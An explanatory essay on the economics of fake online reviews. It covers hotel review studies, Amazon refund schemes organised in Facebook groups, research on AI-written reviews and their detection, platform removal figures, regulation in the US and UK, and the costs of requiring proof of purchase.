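In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Expedia accepted a review only from someone who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor accepted reviews from anyone. They collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in about 50 US cities in October 2011.

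A simple comparison of the two sites would prove little, because their users may have different tastes. The researchers therefore looked at which hotels had the most to gain from cheating. A hotel can win guests by making the hotel next door look bad. An independent hotel with a small owner also risks less than a company with forty hotels, all of which could suffer if one were caught. For each hotel they calculated

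gap = share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor − the same share on Expedia.

They then tested whether this gap was larger for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre, after adjusting for the hotel's city, age, official star rating and other features. They ran the same test on five-star reviews, comparing hotels by who owned them.

| Comparison | Reviews | Difference in the gap |
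|---|---|---|
| Any neighbour, against none | One- and two-star | +1.9 points |
| Independent neighbour with a small owner, against none | One- and two-star | +4.7 points |
| Independent hotel, against a chain hotel | Five-star | +2.4 points |
| Owner with several hotels, against a small owner | Five-star | −3.1 points |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, 30 of them with one or two stars. For such a hotel, 4.7 percentage points is about six extra bad reviews. The five-star results imply that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

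The evidence on bad reviews is stronger than the evidence on five-star reviews. Guests can rarely tell who owns the hotel next door, so it is hard to think of an honest reason for TripAdvisor's users to mark a hotel down because of its neighbour's owner. But TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain some of the extra five-star reviews. Adjusting for the hotels' other features also shrank the five-star effects by about half, while most of the neighbour effects remained.

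The method measures only differences between hotels. If every hotel faked ten reviews, the gaps between them would stay the same. So the study shows that more cheating happened where a review didn't require a booking, but not how much cheating there was in total.

The booking rule also seems to have reduced the number of reviews. The average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia, about a third as many as on TripAdvisor. The rule probably explains only part of that difference, because TripAdvisor was mainly a review site and Expedia mainly a booking site.

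### Refunding the purchase

Requiring proof of purchase deters fake reviews only if fake purchases are expensive. Amazon labels reviews "Verified Purchase" when the reviewer bought the product there, and some sellers get this label for fake reviews by paying for the purchases themselves. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines how they do it.

Sellers advertised their products in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". A member bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. To avoid suspicion, sellers asked reviewers to find the product through Amazon's search instead of a link, and usually to wait ten days before posting.

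In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though the same people often belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted the groups, but they quickly reappeared. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked out about 1,500 products from the posts and tracked them on Amazon.

The accounts in this trade belong to real people, so it is not a Sybil attack. Most of these people presumably use their accounts for ordinary shopping too. They would pass a phone check, a document check or a live face scan, and each could hold a genuine personhood credential. Limiting each person to one account would therefore not solve the problem.

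### What a refunded purchase adds to the cost

The seller gets most of the refund back, because Amazon pays the seller for the sale. What remains is the cost of the item and the amounts that other parties take along the way. In the calculation by He and colleagues, a fake review without an extra payment costs

M + P(t + f + k),

where M is the cost of making the item, P its price, t the sales tax rate, f PayPal's fee and k Amazon's commission. They use 6.56% for tax, 2.9% for PayPal and, in some product categories, 8% for Amazon.

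For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller refunds $27.37, including tax and PayPal's fee, and receives $23 from Amazon. The seller loses $4.37 in cash and a $15 item, or $19.37 in total, about 160 times the price of the phone code.

The table applies the same formula to other cases. The last column shows the cost of a bad review of a competitor's product, where the attacker refunds the full price but receives nothing from the marketplace.

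| What the reviewer has to do | Good review of own product | Bad review of a rival's product |
|---|---|---|
| Verify an account by phone | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| Buy a $25 item that costs $15 to make | $19.37 | $27.37 |
| Buy a $25 item that costs $5 to make | $9.37 | $27.37 |
| Buy a $3 ebook, if the marketplace keeps 30% | $1.18 | $3.28 |
| Download a free app | $0 beyond the account | $0 beyond the account |

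Proof of purchase is therefore a much weaker defence for digital content than for goods. An extra copy of an ebook costs nothing to make, so an author who funds fake purchases loses only the tax, the fee and the marketplace's share. If the book in the opening example were priced at $3, ten verified reviews would cost its author about $12. That's ten times the cost of the phone codes, but most authors could afford it. Free apps can be downloaded without any payment, so a download is even weaker evidence that a reviewer is genuine.

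Whether $19.37 is worth paying depends on how many extra sales the review brings. The product that costs $15 to make earns $8 on each ordinary sale, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to break even. The product that costs $5 to make earns $18 and needs only about half a sale. If both sell for $25, the cheaper one to make is likely to be the worse product, so the refund scheme suits sellers of poor goods best.

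Purchase checks also do more to prevent attacks on rivals than to prevent self-promotion. He et al. considered fake bad reviews unlikely on Amazon because they cost more and the attacker shares the benefit with every other competitor. Signs of such attacks were the clearest result at TripAdvisor, where a bad review required no booking and the hotel next door was the obvious alternative.

### What the reviews did for sales

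In the weeks after a seller began recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating of each week's new reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled from about six a week. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to roughly 20, but the reviewers' own refunded purchases could account for most or all of that increase. Many sellers also cut their prices or bought more advertising at the same time.

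Amazon deleted a large number of reviews in March 2020, which allowed a better test. Sellers who happened to start recruiting reviewers around then lost many of the reviews they had paid for. He and colleagues compared 74 of these sellers' products with 1,307 products whose sellers had started recruiting at other times. Both groups had recruited reviewers, so the reviewers' own purchases should largely cancel out in the comparison.

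The paper measures sales by Amazon's sales rank, in which a lower number means more sales. Products that kept their reviews ended up with a rank about 31% lower than if they had followed the same path as the unlucky group. (The paper gives 45.5% because it converts the logarithm in the wrong direction.) The margin of error is wide, from roughly 14% to 45%, because the unlucky group was small. A 31% lower rank doesn't mean 31% more sales, but the result is good evidence that fake reviews persuade real buyers.

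Sales and ratings fell after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. These ratings suggest that most sellers who bought reviews had worse products than the reviews implied, and were not honest sellers trying to get a good new product noticed.

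### How long fake reviews stayed up

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products, compared with 23% for competing products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying reviews. This suggests that Amazon could identify some of the fakes.

Deletion was slow, though. Deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, and half had lasted at least 53 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, and the average was 23. Most sellers had therefore finished their campaigns and made the extra sales long before the reviews disappeared.

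The "Verified Purchase" label was little help in finding fake reviews, because it appeared on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the others. The deleted reviews were also longer and had more photos, which readers would normally take as signs of a real customer.

A product's position in Amazon's search results improved during a campaign and stayed better for at least two months afterwards. Deleting the reviews doesn't remove this benefit, so He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could lower the position of products whose sellers are caught buying reviews.

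### What an account's history is worth

Sellers in the Facebook groups wanted reviewers in the United States who had already posted reviews on Amazon, presumably because they believed Amazon trusts such accounts more than new ones. Reviewers therefore have something to lose, since anyone Amazon bans has to build up a new review history before getting free products again.

Amazon seems to detect fake reviews partly by looking at each reviewer's history. In its March 2020 purge, the deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. A customer who gives five stars to one unknown brand of humidifier looks normal, but one who does the same for thirty unknown brands in two months stands out.

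Reviewers who have posted only once are much harder to judge. In the hotel study, 23% of TripAdvisor reviews came from accounts with no other review. Nearly 48% of these reviews gave five stars, compared with 38% of all TripAdvisor reviews, and they were more common at independent hotels. That fits with owners creating accounts to praise their own hotels, but people who rarely write reviews may also do so only after an unusually good or bad stay. If TripAdvisor had ignored first reviews, it would have discarded almost a quarter of its content, including honest reviews from new users.

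A sudden burst of reviews, another common warning sign, can be just as misleading. Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses, separates verified reviews, which it links to a confirmed transaction or experience, from unverified ones. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked at days on which a company received 100 or more reviews of one kind. About 85% of the reviews in these bursts were verified. Many may have followed company emails asking customers for reviews.

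### Reviews written by AI

AI does little to reduce the cost of a fake review when the seller refunds the reviewer's purchase. A typical review in either of the studies below is about 30 words long, so AI saves only a few minutes of typing, which is worth little next to a $25 refund. On a site that doesn't ask for a purchase, writing could easily have been the main expense, so AI should matter most there.

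It also makes fakes harder to recognise by their style. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of household products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake ones. They told the model to include spelling mistakes and slang and to vary the length, based on patterns in 1,000 real reviews. They then showed all 50 reviews to 288 people in the UK.

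The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes. The more stars a real review gave, the more likely they were to call it fake, while fake reviews with few stars usually fooled them. Someone attacking a competitor may therefore be more convincing than someone praising their own product.

Seven general-purpose AI models did no better, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. On average, they caught only 9% of the fakes. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems everywhere are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they rely on trustworthy purchase verification.

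That conclusion is too sweeping about detection. The models date from early 2025 and were not built for this task, and the test was small, with fifty reviews from one product category. Jabarian and Imas found a commercial detector that did well on a set of texts that included Amazon reviews. But as with books, even a perfect detector wouldn't separate honest sellers from dishonest ones, because a customer who bought the kettle may ask a chatbot to tidy up the review, and a member of a Facebook group can write a dishonest one by hand.

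Nobody has a reliable figure for how many published reviews are AI-written fakes. A 2023 UK government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, but that estimate includes fakes written by people.

Lerman and colleagues looked for AI's influence without classifying individual reviews. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, and ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. They assumed fakers would respond to better or cheaper models and verified reviewers would not. They compared how the two kinds of review changed between the week before each date and the week after.

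Relative to verified reviews, the share of one-star reviews among unverified ones rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by less than 0.02 stars. If the one-star increase applied equally to the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews in the weeks after the ten dates, it would amount to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews.

The researchers suggest that businesses were using AI to attack their competitors. That would fit the hotel study, which found bad reviews of neighbouring hotels on the site that didn't require a booking. They also point out that Trustpilot may catch fake praise more easily than fake criticism, which would make the remaining reviews more negative than the ones people submitted.

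This result is only suggestive, because the effect peaked three to five days after each date, which is very quick for a business to adopt a new model. The study's other evidence is mixed. Unverified reviews didn't clearly increase in number, and they didn't become measurably more alike, although the researchers had expected AI to make them so. Model releases had an effect but price cuts did not. That makes sense if fakers care about quality, since a short review costs a tiny fraction of a cent to generate at any of these prices.

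### What the platforms remove

Apple says it processed more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked nearly 195 million of them, or about 15%. Google says it blocked 160 million on Google Play. According to company reports cited by Lerman and colleagues, Trustpilot removes about 6% of its reviews as fake each year, and its software finds about 82% of those.

These percentages don't show which company has the bigger problem. Apple's total includes star ratings without text, which are even easier to fake than reviews. As with the stores' counts of banned developers, none of the figures shows how many fakes got through or how many honest reviews the companies blocked.

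An outside test would be more informative. Researchers could join the groups where sellers recruit reviewers, record which reviews the sellers paid for, and check how many were still up a week later. He et al. came close to this on Amazon, but they tracked products rather than individual purchased reviews.

### Punishing the business that benefits

A fake reviewer has little to lose, but the business that pays for the review may have a lot. If the business sells on Amazon, Amazon can also hold its payout. Review sites such as TripAdvisor can't hold payouts, but they can warn customers. Mayzlin and colleagues describe how TripAdvisor put a red badge on an Irish hotel's page after an executive there solicited positive reviews. TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

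Such penalties work best on businesses with an established name. Almost none of the sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands, and a seller can replace an unknown brand cheaply. The marketplace then has to link accounts again to recognise the same owner behind the next brand.

A competitor could buy fake five-star reviews to get a rival punished, as with fake plays in music. That might cost 12 cents a review on a site that doesn't require a purchase. If the site requires proof of purchase, the competitor would have to pay $27.37 for each review of a $25 product, and the rival would earn money on every sale. Requiring a purchase therefore makes it safer to punish the seller who benefits from fake reviews, though the site should still look for evidence of who paid for them.

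Governments have also begun to penalize fake reviews. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from buying, selling or creating them, including AI-generated ones, with a maximum penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. For a seller who pays $19.37 for a review, a one-in-2,600 chance of a $50,000 fine would roughly double the expected cost.

The chance may be even lower for many sellers. He and his colleagues found trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China, where a US regulator would struggle to collect a fine. Earlier enforcement hadn't deterred sellers either. The FTC brought a case over purchased Amazon reviews in February 2019, but the Facebook groups were busy that autumn. Under the new rule, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025.

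The UK's ban on fake reviews, in force since April 2025, also requires sites to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it can act against a marketplace with British customers even when it can't reach the seller. In 2025 it obtained commitments from Google and Amazon under older consumer law. Google agreed, among other things, to put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses it catches using fake reviews.

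### Whose reviews go missing

A strict proof-of-purchase rule excludes people who have used a product but didn't buy it through the site hosting the reviews. A guest who booked directly with a hotel couldn't review it on Expedia. At an online bookshop, the same rule would exclude anyone who borrowed a book from a library or received it as a present.

Removing unverified reviews can also make the remaining reviews too positive. On Trustpilot, unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than verified ones for the same company, even before the AI releases that Lerman and colleagues studied. Fake attacks could explain part of that gap, but the researchers also suggest that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous and that businesses may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. Unverified reviews made up 40% of the total, so Trustpilot would lose a large amount of content,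 and probably much of its honest criticism, by removing them.

Requiring real names would make that worse. A tenant reviewing a landlord, or a patient reviewing the only dentist in town, may reasonably fear the consequences. A site can reduce the risk by checking the receipt privately and publishing the review under a pseudonym, but the business may still recognise the customer from the details of the complaint.

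Amazon and the travel site Orbitz compromised by accepting both verified and unverified reviews and labelling the verified ones. Mayzlin and colleagues warn that this may discourage people from posting unverified reviews, and that the site still has to decide whether to count them in the average rating. The site could show unverified reviews but leave them out of the average, so that a detailed complaint can still warn buyers but unverified fake five-star reviews can't change the score.
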